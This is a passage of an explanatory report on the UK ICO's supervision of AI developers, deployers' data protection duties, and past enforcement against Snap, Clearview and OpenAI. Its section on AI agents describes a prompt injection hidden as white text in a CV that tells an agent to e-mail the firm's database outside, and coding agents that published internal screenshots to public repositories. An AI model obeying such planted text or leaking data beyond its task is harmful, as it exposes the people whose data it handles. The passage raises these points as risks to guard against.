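£30 million − £2 million − £1 million = £27 million

The rival keeps that saving and the model it trained. A developer that complied early might reasonably conclude that next time it should wait for the ICO to contact it.

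The ICO can reply that it approached the main competitors together, which should make their future costs more equal. It can also argue that a rival that scraped data may have acted lawfully, because scraping can pass the legitimate interests test, and that a saving from a lawful choice is ordinary competition. Delli Santi does not name a company that lost business by complying early. These replies are reasonable for future conduct and for developers that could justify scraping. They are weak for any developer that ignored objections or hid its sources, because a commitment to behave better lets it keep whatever it gained, while a fine can take account of those gains.

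### The duty to support growth

The ICO has a duty to consider economic growth, known as the Growth Duty, which it mentions alongside its growth commitments in a June performance report (ICO, 2026). Critics fear the duty makes the regulator reluctant to act against companies the government wants to attract. The signatories of the 2025 letter accuse the ICO of treating growth and innovation as grounds to tolerate unlawful online advertising, and Erdos criticises ministers for pressing regulators to prioritise growth.

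The growth duty gives the ICO only a limited excuse for not enforcing. Delli Santi quotes the statutory guidance, under which the duty "does not legitimise non-compliance with other duties or objectives". The guidance adds that unlawful conduct harms legitimate businesses and discourages them from investing in compliance. On that reading, enforcement against a developer that broke the law would support growth.

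The ICO can best answer this case by pointing to its recent record. The value of its UK GDPR fines rose more than eightfold in 2025/26, while it was reporting to ministers on growth, and it opened a formal investigation into X.AI. Its work on website cookies also suggests that it can combine persuasion with threats. By May 2026, 99% of the UK's 1,000 most visited websites passed its checks, and it had sent 20 preliminary enforcement notices to sites that had not. However, this approach is easier to apply to websites than to training data, because anyone can inspect a cookie banner.

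The fines, despite their total, are limited evidence of the ICO's independence, because ministers who want more investment in AI have little reason to object when it punishes poor security or protects children. An order to stop training would test that independence much more, but the ICO has not issued one. Still, there is no direct evidence that growth policy decided how the ICO treated the ten developers, and Erdos himself blames weak enforcement mostly on the regulator's internal culture. Monaghan's independent review may provide better evidence of how much ministers influence the regulator's decisions.

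## What the approach means for organisations that deploy AI

Supporters and critics of the ICO's approach argue mostly about the ten developers, but far more organisations use foundation models than train them. A school, shop or recruitment firm that buys an AI product is a deployer. The October commitments may lead its suppliers to share more information, but they do not remove any of its own duties. It still needs a lawful basis, an accurate privacy notice and a way to answer people who ask for their data.

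Many deployers only partly understand the AI they buy. In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 financial firms and found that outside suppliers provided a third of the AI applications in use, up from 17% two years earlier. Only 34% of the firms said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% said they partly understood it, largely because they relied on other companies' models. Those firms have compliance departments, so small businesses probably understand less.

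### Who is responsible for which data

The UK GDPR assigns responsibility separately for each use of personal data, so one AI product can have several controllers. The developer is the controller for the training data because it chose what to collect. A customer that signs up later had no part in that choice, but it decides to put its own clients' details into the product, so it is the controller for that use.

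The ICO made a similar distinction in 2024. Edwin Coe reports that the ICO treats developing a model and developing an application on top of it as different purposes. A developer's legitimate interests assessment therefore covers only the developer's own processing, and a customer cannot rely on it alone to establish a lawful basis for the customer's processing.

The table gives the usual division. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

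| Personal data | Usual controller | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Material used to train the original model | Developer | The customer helped to choose the material |
| Prompts, including uploaded documents | Deployer, with the supplier as its processor | The supplier also uses the prompts to improve its own models |
| Outputs about a person | Deployer | The supplier keeps the outputs for its own purposes |
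| Examples for fine-tuning the model for one customer | Deployer | The supplier reuses the examples for other customers |
| Logs that help the developer detect misuse | Often the developer | The developer keeps them only on the customer's instructions |

Many of the practical problems arise from prompts. A supplier acting as a processor may use them only as the customer instructs. If it decides to train its own models on them, it becomes a controller for that training. Several chatbot companies train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but by default they don't train on those from business accounts. An employee who pastes a CV into a personal account may therefore be giving the developer training data without the employer knowing.

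The contract does not settle who is the controller. Developers may sell access on non-negotiable terms that name the customer as controller and the developer as processor. Kathryn Wynn, a partner at the law firm Pinsent Masons, warned during the 2024 consultation that such a "one size fits all" approach was unlikely to be accurate. When the ICO audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools that year, it found that some had wrongly described themselves as processors and tried to pass all responsibility for compliance to the recruiters.

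Developers and deployers can also be joint controllers if they decide together why and how to use the data. *Decoding the ICO's generative AI guidelines*, by the law firm Hamlins, says developers and deployers should define their roles according to the specific processing.

A small buyer may be a joint controller even if it had to accept the supplier's terms. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), the EU's Court of Justice held that a German education company with a Facebook page was a joint controller. The company could not control how Facebook tracked visitors, but it had enabled the tracking by setting up the page and could obtain statistics in return. The court limited this kind of responsibility in *Fashion ID* (2019). An online shop that embedded Facebook's "Like" button was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it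 afterwards.

UK courts can still draw on both judgments. By analogy, a recruiter might share responsibility for sending applicants' answers to a developer that trains on them, but not for the developer's earlier scraping of the web. Joint control can have serious consequences for a small company. A person can exercise her rights against either controller and, if both are responsible for harm to her, claim full compensation from either. The controller that pays can try to recover a share from the other, but this may be difficult if their contract caps the supplier's liability.

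Unlawful training may also cause problems for later users of a model. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB said a deployer should make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer built the model lawfully, including whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. If the model is truly anonymous, a breach during training should not affect the lawfulness of its later use.

The opinion does not bind UK deployers, but it reveals a side effect of supervision. The programme produced no formal findings, so the absence of one does not show a buyer whether the training was lawful. Buyers also should not treat a developer's place on the ICO's list as approval.

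### What a buyer can check

A buyer's ability to check a model depends partly on how the developer releases it. Slaughter and May's *ICO and CMA collaborate on foundation models* describes a spectrum from closed to open access. Anyone can view, modify and use some or all of an open model's main components, such as its code, parameters or data. Customers of a closed model normally send text to the developer's servers and receive an answer.

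An organisation can run an open model on its own computers, so its prompts do not have to reach the developer. But if the developer releases the model's parameters without the training data, the organisation cannot search that data for a person's name.

An organisation that buys a closed model can read the contract, ask which other companies handle the data, check the settings for keeping conversations, and test how the product behaves. The buyer cannot inspect the filters the developer says it used or confirm that the developer has deleted an old conversation. It may not notice when the developer replaces the model with a new version, and its earlier tests may then no longer be reliable.

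Even careful testing leaves considerable uncertainty. Suppose a firm puts 300 varied test questions to a chatbot and it never reveals one person's details to another. By a standard statistical rule, the firm can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about:

3 ÷ 300 = 1%

If the chatbot has 4,000 similar conversations a year, a result with no failures is still compatible with:

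4,000 × 1% = 40 disclosures a year

In March 2025, the ICO and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which also enforces consumer law, acknowledged that deployers depend on developers. They did so in *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models*, a joint article for the DRCF, a forum through which UK digital regulators cooperate. They wrote that developers should give deployers "the right information about the model, training data and risks", whether the model is open or closed. Deployers need this information to make informed decisions and verify their own compliance.

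The October changes give deployers only some of the information they need. A deployer can learn from a clearer public notice why the developer used personal data, but it also needs test results, details of known weaknesses and warning of new versions. Developers publish some of this in model cards, which describe a model's intended uses, tests and limits. Even with a good model card, a deployer cannot predict how the model will perform in its own product.

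### What lawyers and consultants advise

After the ICO set out its plans in May 2026, Ward, of the UK law firm Burges Salmon, told in-house legal teams in *Artificial intelligence ICO set outs its plan for safe AI innovation* that the regulator was not trying to slow the adoption of AI but expected organisations to build in compliance from the start. For a 30-person company, which is unlikely to have an in-house legal team, this means checking a product before accepting the supplier's terms, while it can still choose another supplier.

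Burges Salmon's *ICO tech futures report agentic AI key takeaways for organisations* reports the ICO's position that AI agents have no legal personality, however independently they act. The organisation that deploys an agent must therefore have governance, oversight and accountability mechanisms. Burges Salmon also suggests that businesses consider responding to the ICO's consultations.

Heaton advises small businesses to start by asking staff which AI tools are already running, because suppliers have added agent features to office software and browsers that the businesses already pay for. For each tool, they should record what it can access, what it can do without approval and who set it up. They should then remove any access the tool does not need and have a person approve decisions about money, jobs or access to a service. Heaton says responsibility mostly does not lie with the company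 that built the tool. This is reasonable for a deployer's own prompts and outputs, but the developer remains responsible for how the tool was trained.

Legal Futures' *AI risk* (2026), a guest article for law firms, calls it "a category error" to treat AI systems as equivalent to document storage. AI systems also draw inferences and generate new material. A questionnaire designed for storage might ask where the supplier keeps a CV and who can open it. For an AI product, the buyer should also ask what the system might infer from the CV, such as a health condition from a gap in employment.

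These advisers sell compliance services or write for people who buy them. Heaton's article ends by promoting his firm's AI advisory work, and Ward's lists Burges Salmon lawyers to contact, so both have an interest in making the duties seem urgent. But the ICO agrees with them on the basic responsibility. Its *Innovation opportunities* describes data protection compliance as a legal requirement and a minimum for everyone who develops or deploys agents.

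The advisers' commercial interest is more a reason to question the urgency of their advice than to question the duties they describe. None of the ICO's eight UK GDPR fines in 2025/26 was for using a chatbot built on a foundation model. A small business that uses one carelessly is probably more likely to receive a complaint or lose a customer than to be fined. Heaton's first steps are still worthwhile because they require little more than staff time.

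### A worked example: a recruitment firm buys a chatbot

Suppose a 30-person firm in Leeds that finds temporary work for teachers wants a chatbot on its website. The chatbot would answer applicants' questions, collect details of their experience and rank the applicants for the firm's consultants. A software company offers a product that uses Anthropic's Claude. One of the applicants is the teacher whose brother posted about her epilepsy.

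The recruitment firm starts by tracing an applicant's answers from the website to the software company, then to Anthropic and perhaps to a cloud provider. The firm is the controller, the software company should be its processor, and Anthropic is probably a further processor working for the software company. The firm needs a written contract with the software company that limits what the software company and Anthropic can do with the answers. It also needs a list of every other company involved.

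#### Lawful basis and health information

The firm can probably rely on legitimate interests to handle applications, but it must record its own assessment. It is better placed than the developer to deal with health information because it is in contact with the teacher and can ask for her explicit consent. It may instead be able to use the condition for employment law duties if it needs the information to arrange adjustments at work.

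The chatbot should not ask about health, and it should pass anyone who raises the subject to a consultant. The teacher might still mention that she cannot drive to a rural school because she had a seizure in March. The firm therefore needs a rule on who can see such a message and when to delete it, and should not use the message in the ranking.

#### Impact assessment and ranking

Before launch, the firm should write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which the UK GDPR requires when processing is likely to create a high risk for people. Using AI to rank job applicants very probably creates such a risk. The DPIA should describe the data, explain why the firm needs the chatbot, and set out the risks and how the firm will reduce them.

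Ranking creates the greatest risk. If the product rejects applicants without meaningful human involvement, the firm must tell them about the decision. It must also let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. The rules are much stricter if the decision relies on special category data. The firm cannot avoid them by having a consultant click "approve". If the consultant approves a ranking of 200 applicants in 10 minutes, each applicant gets:

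(10 × 60) ÷ 200 = 3 seconds

The firm should also test the ranking for discrimination, for example by submitting 200 invented CVs twice and changing only the names. If the product shortlists 80 CVs (40%) under one set of names and 60 (30%) under the other, the firm should not use the ranking until someone has explained the difference. This test does not require access to the model's internal workings. In its 2024 audits, the ICO found that some recruitment tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and that others guessed gender or ethnicity from details such as a name.

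#### Questions for the supplier

Anthropic's revised notice for non-users describes its separate purposes for using personal data in model development. The notice helps answer some, but not most, of the questions a deploying firm should ask before signing.

| Question | Why the firm needs the answer | Does the revised notice help? |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the developer use personal data in training? | To describe the model in the DPIA and answer applicants' questions | Yes, this is its main use |
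| Does any supplier train on our applicants' answers? | That supplier would be a controller for the training, and applicants would need to know | Little, because the firm needs a promise in its own contract |
| How long does each company keep the conversations, and in which countries? | To set deletion dates and check the rules on sending data abroad | Little, for the same reason |
| What did tests for memorised personal data find? | To judge whether the chatbot might reveal information about strangers | Only if the developer publishes the results |
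| Will you warn us before changing the model? | To repeat the tests on ranking and privacy | No |
| Who will help us answer an access request? | The firm normally has one month to reply | Partly, because it can direct people to the developer about training data |

Apple's promised additions to its legitimate interests assessment would help a buyer less, because Apple does not have to publish that document.

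If the teacher asks for her data, the firm must find her conversation, her ranking and any notes about her. It does not have to search Anthropic's training set for her brother's post, but it can tell her how to ask Anthropic. It is unlikely that the chatbot memorised the post, but if it had, and its output showed a consultant that she had epilepsy, the firm would hold health information about her and be responsible for how it used that information.

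The software company may refuse to answer some of these questions or to change its standard terms. The firm could then choose another supplier, buy the chatbot without the ranking feature, or use it only for general questions about pay and working hours, which applicants can ask without giving their names. Sending less data is often more effective than negotiating a better contract when the customer has little bargaining power.

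A business can also supply training data without buying an AI product. Steelwise, Heaton's firm, says new Meta terms dated 30 October 2026 let Meta crawl and train its AI on any website associated with a business that has a Facebook page, advertises on Instagram or uses WhatsApp Business. Steelwise says there is no opt-out. The recruitment firm should therefore check whether its website includes teachers' names, photographs or testimonials it does not need to publish.

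### The call for evidence on AI agents

A year later, the software company might offer the firm an agent that reads its inbox, updates applicants' records and books interviews. The ICO defines an agent as software that carries out tasks "with varying levels of sophistication and automation", according to JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*. This definition covers simple tools as well as systems that plan many steps for themselves.

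The ICO's call for evidence on agents ran from 8 October to 20 November 2026, alongside its enquiries to developers. It was open to developers, deployers and other experts. Heaton turns its six themes into questions that any business can ask about its own tools.

The first theme is security. An applicant could hide white text on a white background in a CV, telling the agent to e-mail the firm's database to an outside address. Agents can also leak data when nobody attacks them. Steelwise describes how coding agents at more than 300 organisations put over 13,000 internal screenshots into public repositories on GitHub, a site for sharing code. People had asked the agents to show their work, and the agents published the screenshots because they could not attach an image.

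*Transparency* is harder with agents because an agent may send data through several suppliers to finish a single task, and the firm must know who those suppliers are before it can tell applicants about them. *Accountability* concerns who answers for a mistake (the firm, the software company or the installer) and whether they have recorded this in writing. The theme of *automated decisions* covers an agent that chooses whom to interview.

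The firm needs a lawful basis for everything the agent does with personal data, just as it would if an employee did the same work. If the agent searched old disciplinary e-mails while trying to book an interview, that would raise issues of fairness and purpose.

In *Innovation opportunities*, the ICO goes further and says that agents "must never take actions that break the law". Deployers cannot guarantee this with a written instruction, because the agent may misread it or find a way round it. Limiting the agent's access is more reliable. If the agent can see only the consultants' calendars and applicants' contact details, it cannot disclose a disciplinary record.

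The call created no new duties. The ICO asked what organisations were already doing and what more support they wanted. Heaton encouraged small firms to respond because they are the least heard in such exercises, even though the resulting guidance affects them most. But an owner who has never asked a supplier where the data goes would have little evidence to send, so the responses may come mainly from larger companies and their lawyers.

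### The planned buyers' resource and the statutory code

Privacy Laws & Business reports that the ICO's promised transparency resource is meant to help organisations, especially small businesses and public bodies, carry out appropriate data protection checks before they buy ready-made, cloud-based AI tools.

A list of questions would save such a firm some legal fees, but it would not make a supplier answer them. The list would be more useful if the ICO also persuaded developers to publish standard answers, so that thousands of customers did not each have to ask. The ICO is well placed to do this because it already knows from its supervision programme what ten large developers can disclose.

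The planned code of practice on AI and automated decision-making will have more legal weight. In early 2026 the ICO was working with the government on the secondary legislation needed to give the code statutory status, according to Wired-Gov's *ICO publishes update to government on economic growth commitments*. The code had not yet been published in October, according to Heaton.

Ward writes that the code will set the standard by which organisations are judged, and that the ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions is an early sign of what the code will contain. This is broadly right, but under the Data Protection Act 2018, failing to follow a statutory code does not in itself make an organisation liable. Courts and the ICO must still take the code into account where it is relevant, so a deployer that departed from it would need a good explanation of how it had otherwise complied with the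 law.

The code is unlikely to arrive soon. In May 2026 the ICO listed developing it among the priorities for 2026/27, which does not commit the ICO to bringing it into force that year. Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) still covered what to expect from the code.

The ICO must consult before it submits the code to ministers, who then lay it before Parliament. Either House has 40 days to reject it, not counting longer breaks, and the code takes effect 21 days after the ICO issues it:

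40 days + 21 days = 61 days

The code cannot take effect until at least two months after it reaches Parliament. A deployer that buys a product in the meantime has to follow existing law and the ICO's general guidance on AI. It should ask for a contract that lets it change the product's settings or end the agreement if the code later requires something the supplier will not provide.

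## Whether the commitments can be checked and are likely to be kept

The October commitments are worth little to people whose data was used in training unless someone can check whether the developers have kept them. Some commitments are easier to check than others. Anyone can read a privacy notice, but usually only the ICO can see a company's legitimate interests assessment (LIA) or the results of its filter tests. Nobody has a reliable way to confirm that a person's data has been removed from a trained model.

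| Commitment | Who can check it | How | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer wording in a privacy notice | Anyone | Compare dated copies | Whether the description is true |
| A better way to object or ask for data | Anyone | Send a request and time the reply | Whether the developer acted on it |
| More detail in an LIA | The ICO | Read the old and new versions | Whether the safeguards work as described |
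| Tougher assessments of safeguards | The ICO, or a specialist it approves | Repeat the tests | Kinds of data that nobody thought to test |
| Removal from future training data | The ICO, or a specialist it approves | Search the data set | Reworded copies of the same information |
| Removal from a trained model | Nobody, reliably | Try to extract the data | Information that a different prompt would reveal |

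If the teacher in Leeds objects to a developer's use of her brother's post, she can see whether the company answers, but not whether it deleted the post from its data set. The ICO could find that out. If an earlier model was trained on the post, neither she nor the ICO could be sure that the model no longer contained it.

### Privacy notices and request forms

Anthropic's change is the easiest to check, because Privacy Laws & Business reported on 13 October that the company had already made it. Anyone can compare the new policy for non-users with an older copy in a web archive to see whether it now explains each purpose separately.

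Apple had not yet made its change at that date, and no deadline had been reported. So if its notice still lacked the promised details in December, that would not show that Apple had broken its promise. Outsiders can check only the notice, not the legitimate interests assessment (LIA).

Press reports do not describe what Meta changed under the programme, so outsiders do not know what changes to look for in its privacy notice. More is known about Muse, a later AI agent for consumers. According to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (24 November 2026), the regulator told Meta before the launch that users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme for Muse, but the scheme does not cover the October commitments.

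Checking a notice properly takes more work than reading one page. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which are now on the ICO's list. They wrote a coding scheme based mainly on California's privacy law and applied it to every policy relevant to each company's chatbot. All six companies appeared to train on users' conversations by default, and the policies often lacked essential information. Repeating the exercise with questions drawn from the UK GDPR could show how much each notice had improved.

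The ICO itself has not published such a baseline, and Almond did not score individual companies when criticising the industry's transparency in 2024. If the ICO reports next year that transparency has improved, outsiders will need their own record of the earlier notices to judge by how much.

They will also need to check more than once, because companies can withdraw information. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from a team led by Stanford researchers, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes in the questions and in the companies covered, and most of the index does not concern personal data. But in 2025, the year the ICO set up its supervision programme, training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

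### Assessments and filters that only the ICO can examine

Poireault lists "tougher assessments of safeguards" among the developers' commitments. This appears to mean the companies will test their own safeguards more strictly, so the ICO would have to decide whether to accept their results or have someone repeat the tests.

Repeating them is feasible for a filter. Suppose a developer says that its filter removes 99% of health information about identifiable people. A specialist could add 1,000 invented posts, similar to the one about the teacher, to a copy of the unfiltered data and run the filter. If the developer is right, the specialist should find about:

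1,000 × 1% = 10 posts left in

If 80 remain, the filter is much worse than the developer said, at least for posts of that kind. The result depends on how realistic the invented posts are, so the specialist should include both plain statements and indirect remarks about health.

None of the press accounts of the October announcement mentions a report by an approved specialist or an independent test of any of the ten developers' filters.

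Outsiders could check compliance more fully in an older case linked to one of these developers. In 2017 the ICO found that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had broken data protection law by giving Google's DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test a medical app. The trust signed a published undertaking to take listed actions, including commissioning an outside audit. It published the audit, by the law firm Linklaters, in 2018, and the ICO announced in 2019 that the trust had completed the required actions. However, the process took two years and began with a formal finding against a hospital, which had less reason to fight the regulator than a technology company defending its main product.

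The ICO's 2024 audits of AI recruitment tools are closer to the present programme. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them fully or in part. That is a good sign of cooperation, but it doesn't show that the companies carried out the recommendations.

### Removal from a trained model

Checking that a developer has removed someone's details from a trained model is nearly as hard as removing them. A tester who gets the model to reveal the teacher's epilepsy knows the information is still there. But even if 500 prompts fail to reveal it, another may succeed, or someone may recover it after the developer compresses the model for release.

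Researchers have also tried to detect whether a particular text was in a model's training data by looking for signs that the model predicts it unusually well, a method called membership inference. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tested several versions of the method on models whose training data was public, so they knew the right answers. In most settings, the methods did barely better than guessing. The teacher could not rely on such a test to prove that a developer had used the post or had stopped using it.

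The public descriptions of the October commitments do not include a promise to erase people's data from existing models. The omission is reasonable, because no one could enforce such a promise. A developer could usefully promise to keep records that the ICO can inspect, showing which posts it deletes from future training data or blocks in its models' answers.

### How AI companies have kept earlier voluntary promises

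The best evidence on whether these companies keep their commitments comes from the United States. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release, protecting them from theft and publicly reporting their limits. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed rubric to score each company on these commitments, based on public evidence of what it did.

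The companies scored just over 50% on average, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. They did worst on securing model weights (the parameters a thief would need to copy a model), where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

All of the ICO's ten developers except DeepSeek were among the 16 companies. The study therefore covers largely the same businesses but different promises. One of the eight commitments did mention privacy, but as a topic for research and not as a set of duties towards people in the training data.

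The scores measure what companies disclosed, so they probably understate what companies did. A company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it. An outside study of the ICO's commitments would have the same problem. Apple could improve its LIA and get no credit because nobody else had read it. A low score on such a commitment would show only that the public had no evidence it was kept.

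A 2025 dispute about Google shows how vague wording can make even a public promise hard to judge. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March but did not publish a model card until about three weeks later. Sixty UK parliamentarians signed a letter accusing it of breaking the safety commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google had described the early version as experimental and said it was honouring its commitments. The two sides disagreed about what counted as a release, though they agreed on the dates. A promise to "update" a document, with no date, could lead to the same kind of dispute.

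The US government has since moved towards deadlines. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes a joint commitment that major AI developers made with the Trump administration in September 2026. The agreed deadlines are 31 December for setting up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators, and 31 January 2027 for internal controls and independent compliance committees. The consequences of missing a deadline are unknown. Even so, from January anyone will be able to ask whether a company has the team it promised, which is much simpler than scoring the open-ended promises of 2023.

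### How much the legal backing matters

The White House scores probably underestimate how well developers will keep their promises to the ICO. Ignoring a White House commitment broke no law, but a company that fails to explain its use of personal data may breach the UK GDPR whether or not it promised anything. The ICO can also demand evidence that a company has not published.

The *Dumfries House Principles* of December 2026 are a useful contrast. They followed a meeting two months earlier at Dumfries House in Scotland, to which King Charles had invited AI companies and others. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that holds conferences on UK-US relations, drafted the ten principles. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which are also on the ICO's list, and the chipmaker Nvidia.

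The companies promise to build AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep it under human control. Other principles concern the environment, fairness and human dignity. LaCasse reports that it is unclear how far the principles bind the companies, and mentions no regulator responsible for enforcing them. The principles have no statute of their own. If one of these companies hid its use of scraped personal data, the ICO could act under Article 14 of the UK GDPR, which lists what a company must tell people. The promise to be transparent alone provides no comparable list to check a company against.

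But a legal duty does not ensure compliance. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues examined consent pop-ups from five leading suppliers on the UK's 10,000 most popular websites. Only 11.8% met the minimum requirements they drew from European law, well over a year after the GDPR took effect. By May 2026, 99% of the top 1,000 sites passed the ICO's checks. The two figures come from different tests and groups of websites, so the gap does not measure the effect of the ICO's checks, but it suggests that companies obey a privacy rule much more reliably when they expect to be checked.

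One of the ten developers has also broken a legally binding promise, and regular outside assessments failed to find the problem. Facebook, now Meta, accepted an order from the US Federal Trade Commission in 2012 that barred it from misleading users about their privacy and required outside assessments every two years. In 2017 the assessor reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. In 2019 the Commission fined the company $5 billion for violating the order, after newspapers had exposed how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained users' data.

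The changes to public notices are the commitments most likely to last, because they take little work and outsiders can easily check them. Apple's additions to its legitimate interests assessment (LIA) should also take little work, and the ICO can ask to see them. Promises to filter data more strictly or honour more objections are less certain to last, because a developer can lose useful training data by keeping them, and only the ICO could notice if a developer stopped keeping them as carefully.

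### What the ICO has disclosed about monitoring

Stan, DIGIT and Poireault all report that the ICO is monitoring the commitments, but none gives a timetable, a method or a date for publishing results. The ICO was more specific in 2015, when Google signed an undertaking over its privacy policy. It published the document, set a deadline of 30 June that year for the main changes and expected further steps over the following two years.

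Meta's scheme for Muse gives slightly more detail about how monitoring might work. The ICO says the scheme will let it scrutinise the technology and users' experience and feedback as the product develops. In its statement, the ICO does not say how often Meta will report, whether the reports will be public or what would happen if Meta stopped sending them. The scheme is voluntary, but that matters less than it would for a body without the ICO's power to compel Meta to answer questions.

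Confidentiality rules explain some of the ICO's silence. Section 132 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence for ICO staff to disclose unpublished information about an identifiable business without lawful authority. Disclosure is lawful, however, if the business consents or if the disclosure is necessary in the public interest. The ICO could ask each developer for permission to publish its commitments, and could name any that refused.

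It is also unclear what happens if a developer misses a commitment. The ICO says it will intervene over avoidable harm or inadequate safeguards, but it does not list a missed commitment as a ground. A developer that abandoned its filters would clearly meet those criteria, but one that never rewrote its LIA might not, because the people in its data would be no worse protected than before. The ICO has good reason not to promise action over every late document. But it has not told companies how long a delay it would tolerate, and critics have no agreed point at which they could call the programme a failure.

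### Findings that would settle the question

Both sides could agree on much of the evidence they would need. Some of it requires only patience and a web browser:

- **Notices:** two people who do not know which version is newer could score all ten developers' notices from before the programme and from late 2027 against Article 14. Clear gains at eight or nine companies would support the ICO. Gains only at Anthropic and Apple would suggest that it had publicised its best examples.
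- **Requests:** volunteers could send every developer the same kinds of access request and objection, each about a real web page that mentions them, and record how many receive a useful answer within the normal one-month limit. The volunteers would have to repeat this a year later, since a company may try harder just after an announcement.

The ICO would have to supply the rest of the information needed to check the commitments. A published list with dates would show which commitments were due, finished or late. Approved specialists could test the filters with invented records, and their reports would show whether the safeguards had improved or only the descriptions of them. Developers could let the ICO publish the share of records each filter caught while keeping the details of the filters secret.

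The ICO's response to the first missed commitment it notices would be the most informative evidence. If it set a short deadline and then issued an enforcement notice for the underlying breach, other developers would have reason to take their own commitments seriously. If it granted repeated extensions in private, the critics' description of supervision as managing stakeholders would be hard to dispute. Outsiders are unlikely to learn of a missed commitment as long as the ICO publishes no deadlines.

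## What formal action against AI developers has achieved

Critics of supervision assume that formal action would achieve more, and regulators in the UK, Italy and Ireland have taken enough of it against AI companies since 2022 to test that. When a regulator threatened to stop a product or a use of data, the company usually changed something within months, and sometimes within days. The two best-known fines led to years of litigation, and neither has yet produced a court ruling on whether the company used people's data lawfully.

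### Snap and Clearview in the UK

Snap added a chatbot called My AI to its messaging app Snapchat in 2023. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's technology, so Snap was a deployer and not the model's developer. The ICO objected to Snap's original data protection impact assessments (DPIAs). According to *UK Trends and Developments* (Regan and Mound, 2025), the ICO was concerned that they had not adequately considered the risks of aiming advertising at 13- to 17-year-olds, of processing special category data on a large scale, or of users not understanding what the chatbot did with their data.

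In October 2023 the ICO issued Snap a preliminary enforcement notice over its chatbot, My AI. Such a notice tells a company what order the regulator intends to make and lets it respond first. The final order could have made Snap stop processing UK users' data for My AI until it had assessed the risks properly. Snap wrote a more detailed assessment and adopted protections for teenagers, including parental supervision, privacy notices at the point of use, content filters by age group and limits on using the chatbot for homework. The ICO closed the case in May 2024 without a fine or a reprimand, so Snap had nothing to appeal.

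Snap's case is the closest UK precedent for what the ICO could have done with the ten developers. Like Apple's promise, it concerned the quality of a document, and the ICO did not have to show that the chatbot had harmed a child. A formal threat led Snap to produce a better document and a safer product in seven months. The ICO also published its decision, so other companies could see why it rejected Snap's earlier assessments and accepted the last one.

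Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from websites and social media to build a database that its customers search by face. In May 2022 the ICO fined it £7.5 million for scraping UK residents' images and issued an enforcement notice, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The notice required Clearview to stop collecting UK residents' data from the public web and to delete any it already held. Clearview contested the case in the courts.

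The litigation since then has been about jurisdiction. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains that in October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal found the ICO had no power to issue either notice. The tribunal held that Clearview was within the territorial reach of the law but outside its subject matter, because its customers were foreign police and government bodies. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed this result. It sent the question of whether the fine should stand back to the First-tier Tribunal, as RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026) points out. Clearview got permission to appeal to the Court of Appeal on 19 December 2025, and Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026) described the case as still at that stage in March.

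Even if Clearview loses its appeal, a tribunal must still decide whether it broke the law. An appeal normally suspends an enforcement notice, so the people in Clearview's database have gained nothing from the notice against it. Clearview had stopped serving UK organisations before the fine. The ICO has gained a ruling that it can act against a foreign company that monitors people in the UK, even if the company has no UK customers. The ruling could be useful against a data broker that supplies scraped material to AI companies. It is less useful against the ten developers, because the UK GDPR already covers companies that offer their products to people in the UK.

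### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used two powers against OpenAI, beginning with an emergency order. ChatGPT had a data breach on 20 March 2023, and ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked the service there and offered to cooperate. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban and listed the measures it required, and ChatGPT returned at the end of the month.

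OpenAI made its privacy policy more visible and gave people in the EU a form for refusing the use of their data in training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. It also introduced age checks. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the regulator with forcing these changes and doubts that OpenAI would have made them voluntarily. Meta is a partial counterexample, since it improved its objection form without an order during its dealings with the ICO in 2024. But by then every large developer knew that a European regulator had taken the best-known chatbot offline.

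The second power was a fine, which took much longer. The Garante opened sanction proceedings in January 2024 and ordered OpenAI that November to pay €15 million and run a six-month public information campaign. It alleged that OpenAI had started training without identifying a legal basis, had an inadequate privacy policy, had not checked users' ages and had not notified the regulator of the breach. It also alleged that OpenAI had never run the information campaign the Garante had ordered in April 2023. If that is right, even a binding order backed by the threat of a ban did not get OpenAI to do everything the regulator asked.

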